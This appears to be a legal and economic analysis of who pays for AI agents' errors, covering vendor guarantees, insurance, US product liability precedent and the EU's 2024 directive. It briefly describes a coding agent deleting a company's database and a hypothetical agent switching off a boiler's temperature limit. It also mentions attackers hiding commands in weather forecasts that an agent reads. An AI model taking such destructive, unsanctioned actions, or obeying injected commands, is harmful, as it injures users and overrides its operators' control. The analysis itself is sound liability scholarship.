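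A service guarantee can put more of the vendor's money at risk. Cloud companies commonly give customers a credit when a service is unavailable for too long, because both sides can measure downtime. An AI vendor could guarantee an error rate of at most 3 percent and let an independent company check a random sample of tasks, as in the rule suggested earlier. If 4 percent of 2,000 sampled tasks contained errors, the sample would have 20 errors above the limit. That number would be scaled up to all the tasks the agent had done, and the vendor would owe a payment for each excess error.

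The advantage of such a guarantee over compensation for losses is that the deployer keeps its reason to make backups. The vendor pays for errors, but the deployer still bears the losses they cause. The vendor doesn't fully control the error rate, however, because a deployer that gives an agent vague instructions will raise it too. The parties would also have to agree on which tasks count and what an error is, as they already must with outcome pricing.

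### Insurance for agents

A deployer that can't recover a loss from its vendor might turn to its insurer, but some insurers are withdrawing from this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest of them doesn't pay for injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals against lawsuits. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks.

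These exclusions would not have made much difference to PocketOS, because standard general liability policies cover damage to tangible property, which doesn't include electronic data. A software company would look instead to professional liability or cyber insurance. Coverage there depends on the policy and on whether the insurer treats an agent's mistake like an employee's.

Specialist insurers fill part of the gap. In 2025 Armilla, a startup, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims over harm caused by an underperforming AI tool. The policy pays if the tool has become worse than the insurer initially expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy has fallen from 95 percent to 85 percent. It would probably not cover a wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95 percent accurate. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, sells AI vendors insurance that lets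 them guarantee their products' performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard.

A deployer that insures itself against an agent's errors pays the premium, and the vendor still loses nothing from an error. If the vendor instead buys insurance to back a guarantee, a higher error rate raises the vendor's own costs, as long as the insurer adjusts the premium to the agent's record.

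A deployer's policy can still improve the vendor's incentives if the insurer quotes a price before the deployer chooses an agent. In the worked model without a safeguard, full cover would cost at least $20 a task for an agent with a 2 percent error rate and $10 for one with a 1 percent rate. A deployer comparing the two quotes would pay up to $10 more a task for the more reliable agent, even if it knew nothing else about either. This would bring Case B close to Case A.

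Insurers don't yet have the data to price coverage for agents so precisely. Vendors also update their models often, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting losses from this year's agent. And because so many deployers use the same few models, a single bad update could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer can spread the risk of house fires by covering homes in many towns, but adding customers doesn't spread the risk of a bad update if they all depend on the same model.

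## Optional safety equipment in United States product liability law

A contract between a machine's maker and its buyer does not bind other people the machine injures, who can usually sue the maker under product liability law. For decades, American courts have used this law to decide who pays for an injury when the buyer turned down a safety device that the maker offered as an extra.

Most of these cases concern design defects, which are part of the machine's plan and so appear in every unit, rather than manufacturing defects such as a cracked bolt. A New York jury decides whether a design is defective by weighing the machine's risks against its usefulness and cost, and considering whether a safer design was available. An optional safety feature makes it easy to prove that one was, because the maker has already designed and priced the safer version. The maker's best defense is that the buyer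 knew about the feature and chose to go without it.

### The bus without an alarm

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, accepted that answer in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) and restated the facts and the rule in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019). In *Scarangella*, a school bus driver was working in her employer's bus yard when a colleague backed a bus into her. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever the bus reversed. Her employer, which had 190 buses, declined it because the alarm was noisy and the yard had suburban neighbors. It told drivers to sound the horn instead, but the injured driver said she heard none.

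The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if three conditions hold. The buyer must know the product and its use thoroughly and be aware that the device is available. The product must have normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the device. The buyer must also be in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for the use the buyer has in mind.

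The bus company met all three conditions. It had long experience with buses, it reversed them only in the yard, where there were no schoolchildren, and it could weigh the noise against the danger better than a manufacturer could. The driver's claim against the manufacturer therefore never reached a jury. Workers' compensation law also barred her from suing the bus company, her employer. A deployer has no such protection against claims by its own customers, as the Air Canada case showed.

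### What the brochure said

The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (2009) shows how the defense can fail. Samuel Passante worked at a warehouse with a dock leveler, a platform that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. He weighed 140 pounds and had to stand on the platform's hinged lip to push it down. A driver pulled away too soon, the lip dropped, and Passante fell. The seller had offered the warehouse a device that locks a truck to the dock, but the manager turned it down, partly because someone would have to operate it and partly because he doubted it worked.

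The warehouse knew about levelers and about the lock, so the first condition was met. The defense failed on the second condition, partly because of the manufacturer's own brochure for the lock. The brochure called the gap between dock and truck the "Danger Zone" and warned that trucks could creep forward even with their brakes on and their wheels blocked. The court let the claim go ahead by four votes to three.

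The dissenting judges thought the majority had misread the rule. In their view, it is enough that some buyers can use the product normally without unreasonable risk, and each buyer should then decide whether to buy the safety device. They also pointed out that even the cheapest lock would have added more than 50 percent to the leveler's cost. If manufacturers have to include every such device, some customers will pay for devices they don't need.

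AI vendors face a similar difficulty when they advertise safeguards. Anthropic promoted Code Review by reporting that the tool raised issues in 84 percent of the company's own large code changes. A lawyer for someone harmed by an unreviewed change would quote that figure. The vendor could reply that most of those issues would have done little damage, but it would be arguing against its own advertising.

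### The rented loader

In *Fasolas*, the buyer was a shop that rented the product to others. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days to clear land on his family's property. A nine-foot tree, still rooted, came through the open front of the cab and crushed him to death. The loader cost about $22,000. Bobcat, the manufacturer, sold a kit with a thick plastic door for about $800 to $1,000, but the rental shop had not bought it.

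A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the shop and half to Bobcat and its distributor. The lower courts had ruled that the *Scarangella* defense could never apply to a product sold to a rental company, because rental companies don't control how customers use the machine. The Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial of the claim against Bobcat and its distributor. The majority reasoned that a rental company may know its customers and refuse to rent for unsuitable jobs, and that it has a financial interest in their safety because they can sue it. The loader also took up to 150 attachments, and requiring every safety device on every rented machine could make it too expensive to rent.

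Judge Rivera argued in dissent that the renter, a homeowner who might get five minutes of instruction, was the one who needed the information. Employees of the shop had testified that they learned what the door was for only after the accident.

Many deployers are in the rental shop's position. A software company might build a vendor's agent into a bookkeeping program, decline the vendor's safeguard and sell the program to thousands of small businesses. Under the majority's reasoning, the vendor could still use the defense if the software company understood how its customers would use the agent. Those customers may not know the safeguard was available.

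### A state that rejects the defense

The Minnesota Supreme Court took a different view in *Bilotta v. Kelley Co., Inc.* (1984). Albert Bilotta, a day laborer, suffered severe brain damage when a loading ramp dropped and a forklift tipped over and pinned him. Kelley, which made the ramp, had patented a "panic stop" that could catch a falling ramp within three inches. The warehouse's contractor had originally asked for a model with panic stops but accepted one without them to save time and money.

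Kelley wanted the court to rule that a knowledgeable buyer who declines a safety device takes on the risk. The court refused, holding that a manufacturer "may not delegate its duty to design a reasonably safe product". It warned that otherwise a whole industry could sell dangerous "stripped down" products and offer every safety device as an option. A jury still considers the device's cost when judging the design, but that cost doesn't decide the case. The court ordered a new trial on liability because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test for a design defect.

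The judges thought a defense like Kelley's could be justified only for equipment with several uses, where the safety device would interfere with uses that don't need it. The panic stop never interfered, and Code Review barely does because it only posts comments, so a Minnesota court would probably be unsympathetic to a vendor that treated Code Review as the customer's choice. A filter that often rejects harmless requests is a better candidate for the exception, because general-purpose agents have many uses and some deployers are better off without the filter.

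### A bank and a ten-person firm

If a court applied New York's three conditions to a deployer that had declined a paid safeguard, the first would require the deployer to have known that the safeguard existed and to have known the product thoroughly. Knowing about the safeguard is the easy part, though not every buyer does. In a 2021 case published by the New York Courts, a truck buyer's testimony that he hadn't known a back-up alarm was available was enough to put the condition in dispute. Thorough knowledge of the product is much harder to have with AI. The bus company had watched buses reverse for decades, whereas a deployer would need to know the agent's error rate on the deployer's own kind of work.

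A large bank can have staff check 2,000 of the agent's tasks, enough to estimate its error rate fairly precisely. A ten-person firm might check 50. If the agent's error rate were 2 percent, the firm would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors. Even at an error rate of 6 percent, that chance would be 5 percent.

Whether an agent meets the second condition depends on the work it does. An agent that drafts letters for an employee to read is reasonably safe without an add-on, and so is one that writes code in a test copy with no access to live data. An agent that changes customers' accounts without supervision is less clearly safe. Under the *Passante* dissent's reading, the safe uses would be enough to meet the condition. The majority looked more closely at the danger in how customers ordinarily used the product.

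The knowledge needed to meet the third condition is split between the deployer and the vendor. The deployer knows the loss per error, *L*, better than the vendor does, because it knows whether a mistake would spoil a newsletter or send a payment to the wrong account. The vendor usually has better evidence of the error rate, *e*, and the catch rate, *d*. The bank can measure both rates and combine them with its own losses, so I think a court should let the vendor rely on the bank's refusal. The small firm would have to guess *e* and *d*, so its refusal is evidence of little more than that it thought the safeguard was expensive.

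Unlike a bus, an agent can also change after the sale, because the vendor can update the model behind it. If the bank declined the safeguard when the agent's error rate was 1 percent and an update raised it to 3 percent, the bank's earlier decision would no longer be informed. To keep the defense, a vendor should have to tell customers about the change and give them a chance to reconsider.

### The warning light on the 737 MAX

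A buyer that declines an extra also needs to know what the basic product does without it. Airlines that bought Boeing's 737 MAX had the wrong information about this. The plane has a sensor on each side that measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A warning on the pilots' display, the AOA Disagree alert, should have appeared when the two sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made this alert standard on every MAX but charged extra for an indicator that displayed the angle itself.

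According to the final report on the plane by the US House Transportation Committee, the alert worked only on planes with the optional indicator, and fewer than 20 percent had one. In 2015 Boeing's software supplier fixed another fault in a way that made the alert depend on the indicator, and Boeing accepted the fix without noticing the side effect. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, decided to postpone the repair until 2020 and told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It kept delivering planes, and a manual it produced for Lion Air a year after the discovery still described the alert as working.

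Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March. In both crashes, bad sensor data set off MCAS, an automated system that pushed the nose down. Neither plane had the indicator, so the alert did not work on either.

The missing alert was only one of nine factors that Indonesian investigators said contributed to the Lion Air crash. It is fifth on Medcom.id's list of the factors, after wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, MCAS's dependence on a single sensor and the lack of guidance for pilots. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarizes the investigators' view that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the crash needed other causes too.

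The House Transportation Committee counted the missing alert as one of three missed chances to find the faulty sensor before Flight 610 took off, because the crew of the plane's previous flight might have seen the warning and reported it. But Boeing and the FAA concluded that the plane was safe without it. In a later statement, *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, the committee's leaders said they had highlighted the problem as a failure of accountability, "not because we believed it was a safety issue".

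The airlines had turned down an indicator and unknowingly lost a warning as well. The same could happen with an AI agent if a standard protection relies on software that comes only with an add-on. Microsoft discloses that some of its agent security depends on functions in its E5 suite, but a vendor might not notice such a dependence, or might notice and say nothing. A deployer that declines an add-on should check that the standard protections still work by having its agent attempt a forbidden action in a test system.

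### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take a precaution whenever it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made the test easier for courts to use. Judges only have to decide who was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis and act upon it", not which precaution was worth its cost. Rivera quoted that phrase in the *Fasolas* dissent.

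For AI agents, the answer can depend on how many people use the model. Suppose a vendor could cut the error rate from 2 to 1 percent with $2 million of extra training. If each error causes a $1,000 loss, this would save $10 a task. Alternatively, deployers could prevent the same errors with an outside safeguard that costs $5 a task.

| Tasks the agent performs | Loss prevented | Cost through training | Cost through safeguards |
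|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| 400,000 | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The vendor pays for training once, while deployers pay for a safeguard on every task. Above 400,000 tasks across all deployers, the vendor can avoid the loss more cheaply. No single deployer would see this from its own bill. One with 10,000 tasks would pay $50,000 for the safeguard, far less than the $2 million for training.

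The party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost must also be able to act. The deployer may be the only one that can keep a backup away from the agent or withhold a powerful access key, and the vendor is usually the only one that can retrain the model. Under Calabresi's principle, the deployer would therefore bear the loss of a database that had no backup, and the vendor would bear losses from a subtle flaw that no reasonable check would have found. Many accidents, like the one at PocketOS, involve failures on both sides.

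### Are market forces enough?

Even if a court can identify the right party, a lawsuit may be an expensive way to make it pay. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the costs of product liability probably outweigh its benefits for many widely sold products. Its first reason is that customers avoid dangerous products even without lawsuits. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

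Customers also pay for safety they can recognize. As in Case A, if buyers know that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accidents, they will gladly pay $25 more, so the manufacturer will include it. Safety regulation also pushes manufacturers to make products safer. Liability may add little to these pressures, and researchers had found no measurable improvement in safety from it for the several widely sold products they had studied.

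The costs are large by comparison. For every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Suppose the deployers in Case B win compensation for 70 percent of the loss from uncaught errors, which is enough to give the vendor a reason to halve the error rate. Halving it cuts the uncaught loss from $8 to $4 a task, and the vendor pays $2.80 of the remaining $4. At a dollar of legal expenses per dollar of compensation, lawyers would cost another $2.80, leaving $1.20 of the $4 gain before subtracting the cost of the improvement. Contract disputes may be cheaper than injury cases, but legal expenses could still eliminate the benefit.

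Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence doesn't support such a sweeping conclusion, even by Polinsky and Shavell's own cost-benefit standard. They also think that standard omits an important function of product liability, which is to give injured people a way to hold a company to account for wronging them. Lawsuits can also produce the information that markets need. Litigation made public the brochure in *Passante* and the rental employees' testimony in *Fasolas*.

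Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is weak when harm is rare, slow to appear, hidden or hard to trace to a product. A security flaw that an agent leaves in a shop's code fits that description better than a crashed login page does. They also see a stronger case for liability to strangers, people who are not the company's customers, because strangers can't respond to harm by buying less from the company. The shop's customers are strangers to the AI vendor. The argument against liability is therefore stronger when a well-informed bank loses its own money than when the harm falls on people whose data the bank holds.

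### Is an AI system a product?

These cases help an injured person only if the law treats the AI system as a product. Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical things and been wary of applying it to information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), for instance, a federal appeals court held that a formula for estimating whether defendants would commit crimes if released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

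In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, which could matter to companies that develop models for other vendors' agents.

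An agent's design may be hard to separate from its expression. A missing confirmation step before the agent deletes a database looks like design, while bad advice in a chat window looks more like expression. The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether the app was defective.

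Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify them as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would also be liable in some cases, such as when they substantially change the system. The bill would restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could include the liability caps in vendors' standard terms. The European Union has already chosen to treat software as a product.

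### Losses that are only money

Even if courts treated every agent as a product, most deployers would still have trouble suing the vendor. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer generally can't use tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contracts, to recover a purely financial loss caused by a disappointing product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered supertankers sued over defective turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves. The Supreme Court refused to let the companies recover repair costs and lost income in tort, reasoning that they had not got what they paid for and that a buyer can protect itself against this through a warranty. The case concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

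The rule limits the online shop to claims under its contract. Its lost sales and engineers' time are financial losses, and the contract probably caps or excludes liability for them. The shoppers who couldn't log in lost only time or money, so they would also struggle to sue the vendor. The rule has an exception for damage to property other than the product, but it is unclear whether a deleted database counts as property for this purpose. States also recognize different exceptions, such as for claims against people who negligently supply false information in the course of business.

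The economic loss rule doesn't block claims for physical injury, such as when an agent running warehouse equipment sends a forklift into a worker. In that case, a vendor that sold a collision check as an extra might well rely on *Scarangella*. But for the office and coding agents that vendors mostly sell today, American tort law usually doesn't change the vendor's share of the loss, *s*, set by the contract.

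## The European Union's new product liability rules

A 1985 European directive made manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without the injured person having to prove that anyone was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly does. From December 9, 2026, it makes AI vendors liable for certain harms to people, and vendors can't exclude that liability by contract. It doesn't cover most of the losses that an agent's error causes a business.

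### What an injured person has to prove

The directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the vendor's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It doesn't count information as a product. If an agent causes damage by opening a valve, the damage comes from the software's action. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is a harder case, because its vendor could argue that the harm came from information.

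A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts ask what the public at large can expect, not what a particular buyer knew or agreed to. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Two rules make a claim easier to prove. Once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The injured person can therefore win without explaining the inner workings of an AI model, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

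Disclosure could be awkward for a vendor that also sells a safeguard, because the safeguard's records may show how often the agent errs and which errors the vendor knew about. Deployers in Case B lack this information. The records would come out only in a lawsuit, but EU countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts, so later buyers could learn from those judgments.

A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, and national law can't cap that liability either. A clause limiting the vendor's liability to 12 months of fees has no effect on a claim by an injured customer.

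### Where and when the rules apply

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 EU countries were supposed to have in place by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries had drafts. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), so at least four countries have acted. Austria's justice ministry had written a draft, but as of December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

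In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. They would have to use the old national law, which is unclear about software, until the country passed a new one.

The national laws will be very similar because the directive permits few differences. One difference that matters for AI is whether a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defense but Finland doesn't. A vendor that sells a safeguard against a particular kind of error would struggle to use this defense, because it knew the agent could make such errors.

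Products already on the market before December 9 stay under the old rules, but this cutoff is harder to apply to an agent that a vendor keeps changing. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets another test, the update has to change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment. It also has to create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Replacing the model behind an agent might meet that test. A vendor could argue that it had foreseen new models in its risk assessment, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

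### The heating company

Suppose a German heating company sells an app under its own name that manages customers' boilers. The app runs on an agent from an American vendor, which rents its model from another company. The vendor also sells a safeguard that blocks dangerous commands, but the heating company declined it to save money. One night the agent tries to clear a fault by switching off the limit on the water temperature. The next morning the shower badly scalds a customer, whose medical costs, lost income and pain come to €100,000.

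### Selling a safer version

The customer will probably argue that the agent was defective because the safeguard would have blocked the command. The vendor can answer that, under the directive, a product isn't defective "for the sole reason that a better product", including an update or upgrade, is or becomes available.

The word "sole" limits how much this provision helps the vendor. The court still has to ask whether the agent without the safeguard was as safe as the public can expect. An agent that can switch off a temperature limit with no check probably isn't. If the safeguard had only cut the time to detect leaks from ten minutes to five, the provision would protect the vendor. A vendor can therefore charge extra for more safety than the law requires, but it risks liability if it sells the required minimum as an add-on.

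The heating company's informed refusal doesn't help the vendor either. In New York, a manufacturer can defeat an injured person's claim by showing that a knowledgeable buyer turned down the safety device. The European test has no such exception because it is based on what the public can expect, and the customer in the shower had never heard of the safeguard. A vendor's warning to run the agent only with the safeguard would be relevant, but under the directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

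The standard can also rise after the sale. Courts normally judge a product by the standards in place when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, courts apply the standards in place when that control ended. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so an agent that runs on its vendor's servers may never leave the vendor's control. If most vendors block dangerous commands by default in 2029, a court could expect the same of an agent that went on sale in 2027.

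### A safeguard that misses the error

If the heating company had bought the safeguard and it had let the command through, the customer could claim that both the safeguard and the agent were defective. Under the directive, a court must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to fulfill that purpose. The directive gives a smoke alarm as an example.

A missed error doesn't by itself prove that a safeguard is defective. People expect a smoke alarm to work almost every time, but they shouldn't expect that of a safeguard whose vendor has disclosed that it catches 60 percent of errors. If the vendor hasn't disclosed the rate, the court will have to work out from the advertising what the public could expect. This gives vendors a reason to publish catch rates and advertise their safeguards carefully.

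The smoke alarm provision may not cover every product that checks an agent's work. A filter that blocks dangerous commands fits it well. Code review fits less well because its main purpose is to find bugs, and few bugs injure anyone, though the same reviewer might check software for a medical device.

The provision changes little for a vendor that sells both the agent and the safeguard, because the customer can recover the €100,000 only once and the vendor already faced liability for the agent. An independent safeguard company, however, becomes liable for injuries that start with another company's mistake. It may need insurance against them, which would raise its price. The agent's vendor would gain from sharing the liability, but would also have less financial reason to prevent the injury. If a court divided the €100,000 evenly between the two companies, prevention would save the vendor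 only €50,000. This is a modest argument for buying both products from one seller, at least where people can get hurt.

### Charging for updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defense if the defect comes from a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the updates are within the manufacturer's control.

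Suppose the heating company's agent reads weather forecasts, and two years after its release attackers learn to hide commands in them. The vendor builds a fix but includes it only in the paid safeguard. If an attack then injures a customer of the basic version, the vendor can't escape liability by arguing that the agent was safe at launch. The same applies if the vendor's update makes the agent worse, for instance by raising its error rate from 1 to 3 percent. In either case, a court would still have to find that the agent was defective.

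The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. It also doesn't hold a manufacturer responsible if the owner fails to install one, although that will rarely matter for an agent in the cloud.

In principle, then, a vendor may charge for making its agent safer, but not for keeping it as safe as it was. This distinction is clear for a fix to a known security hole, but much less clear for a new model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind. The vendor would call the new model an upgrade, while an injured person would argue that it was maintenance the vendor should have done earlier.

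### Who pays the scalded customer

The customer can sue several companies. The heating company counts as a manufacturer because it put its name on the app, and it is liable for a defective component as well as for its own work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about any business that sells an agent under its own brand. The vendor is liable as the manufacturer of the agent, which is the defective component. The model's developer could also be liable, but only if the model itself was defective, and it could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or the vendor's instructions. Because the vendor is American, the customer can also sue the company that imported the agent into the EU or the vendor's authorized representative there.

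The customer can recover the full €100,000 from any one of the liable companies, and will most likely sue the heating company, which is in the same country and sent the bills. A health insurer that paid for the treatment may be able to take over that part of the claim. Insurers have lawyers and plenty of practice, so a claim like this is more likely to reach court than a complaint about an airfare.

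If the heating company had only used the agent in its own control room, rather than supplying it to customers, it would usually not count as a manufacturer. The customer could sue the company for negligence under ordinary national law. The vendor would still owe the injured person the full amount for a defective agent, because someone else's omission, such as declining a safeguard, doesn't reduce that amount. Only the customer's own fault can reduce it. The directive's example is a person who negligently fails to install an update, and it would be hard to justify treating a customer who declined to pay for an upgrade the same way.

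After paying, the heating company can try to recover some or all of the money from the vendor under national law. A court dividing the loss between the two companies could hold the heating company's refusal of the safeguard against it. The contract could also limit the recovery, because the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person. If the vendor's terms cap its liability at €12,000 and national law upholds the cap, the heating company will bear at least €88,000.

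The directive explicitly allows one such arrangement, in which a small software company's business customer agrees in advance not to seek repayment from it. It doesn't address whether a large vendor can do the same. Germany's draft law left the provision out because ordinary contract law already allowed the same result, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

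If the customer instead sues the vendor, the vendor pays the €100,000 and may then demand it back from the heating company under an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's business terms. But if the heating company has only €30,000 left, the vendor bears the other €70,000. Even a vendor with a very favorable contract therefore has a reason to care about injuries caused by the agents it sells to small deployers.

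### Why the deleted database isn't covered

PocketOS, a company that lost its database to a coding agent, could not have won compensation under the new rules even if it had been based in Germany and the rules had applied. The directive compensates only natural persons.

A sole trader who lost the same database would qualify as a natural person, and the directive covers the destruction of data, including the cost of restoring it. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately. The exclusion for physical property is narrower and applies only to things used exclusively for work.

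Claims by PocketOS's customers, the car rental businesses, would fail for the same reasons. The people who came to collect cars were natural persons, but they lost time and perhaps money, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

| What the agent's error causes | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Deletion of a customer's private photos | Yes, unless the customer can restore them at no cost |
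| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
| Deletion of a file used for both work and private life | No |
| Damage to a plumber's tools, used only for work | No |
| A payment to the wrong account | No |
| A company's lost sales, repair costs or database | No |

Payments may prove to be the directive's most important gap for consumers as they hand more errands to agents. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, ActuIA reports. The directive would not help a European customer in that position, although payment or contract law might.

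For a business deployer, contracts still determine who pays for nearly everything in the bottom half of the table, and standard contracts put the vendor's share of the loss close to zero. The directive raises that share only a little. If 5 percent of the losses from uncaught errors were injuries and other harm that the directive covers, and the vendor paid for all of it, halving the error rate in Case B would cost the vendor $5.50 a task instead of $6. For an agent that controls boilers or drives forklifts, the directive could cover most of the loss, and the vendor would then gain from making the agent more reliable.

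### The AI Act and the directive that the Commission withdrew

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers that apply before anyone is hurt. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks, test accuracy, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can supervise it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs. Under the product liability rules, by contrast, poor supervision by a deployer doesn't reduce what the vendor of a defective agent owes an injured person. Authorities began enforcing parts of the act, including new transparency rules, on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission,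 which drafts EU laws, had proposed that they apply by December 2027 for most systems and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Once those duties apply, breaching them could also help establish liability under the directive. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the directive mentions products that lack legally required logs. A vendor that sold such logs only as an add-on, as Microsoft once did with its record of email access, would make an injured person's case much easier to prove.

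The Commission proposed a third law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover more of the remaining cases, but withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, including claims by businesses and claims against deployers. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, replied that the act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

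Reviving the proposal would give PocketOS only limited help. A company with a deleted database could more easily show that the vendor was careless and that this caused the loss, but its contract would still exclude liability for lost data and cap the vendor's liability for other losses.

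## How moving costs onto deployers changes investment in base-model safety

Standard contracts leave deployers with most of the losses from an agent's errors, and regulators can add to deployers' costs by requiring them to make the finished product safer. A vendor might then spend less on base-model safety, because its customers have to deal with the remaining errors. Two formal models of this give different results. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement on deployers can make the vendor stop investing in safety altogether. Tsoy finds that requirements on deployers never reduce the vendor's investment. In both models, the vendor trains the AI model it sells.

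### A requirement that backfires

Laufer and colleagues start with one vendor and one deployer. The vendor brings the product to safety level *x*, and the deployer then raises it to a final level *y*. In their main example, the vendor's work costs *x*² and the deployer's costs (*y* − *x*)². Each further improvement costs a company more than its last, so the total cost of reaching any safety level is lowest when each company does half the work. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals *y*. The companies agree how to divide that revenue before either invests.

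If the vendor and deployer divide the revenue equally, the vendor earns *y*/2 − *x*² and the deployer earns *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². Each company improves safety until any further improvement would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. Each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. If the vendor invests nothing, the deployer has to provide all of that safety itself. This costs it 0.240 out of its revenue of 0.245, but a profit of 0.005 is still better than leaving the market. The vendor earns 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.1875, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.49.

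Before the regulation, the vendor could also have stopped investing, but the deployer would then have raised safety only to 0.25, and the vendor would have earned 0.125. The requirement guarantees the vendor a fairly safe product whether or not it invests. The deployer's safety costs almost quadruple, and the two companies together spend nearly twice as much as before on a slightly less safe product.

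With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Safety falls most, by a quarter, just above 0.375. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range is wider when the vendor's share is larger. By their formulas, it runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the vendor gets 20 percent of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it gets 80 percent.

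A regulator is unlikely to set a standard below current practice on purpose, but it may set one standard for many kinds of deployers. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three deployers in different fields, where products differ in both performance and safety. A requirement on the deployers alone makes the product less safe in two of the fields. In simulations with one deployer, when only the deployer is regulated, the vendor often puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the deployer.

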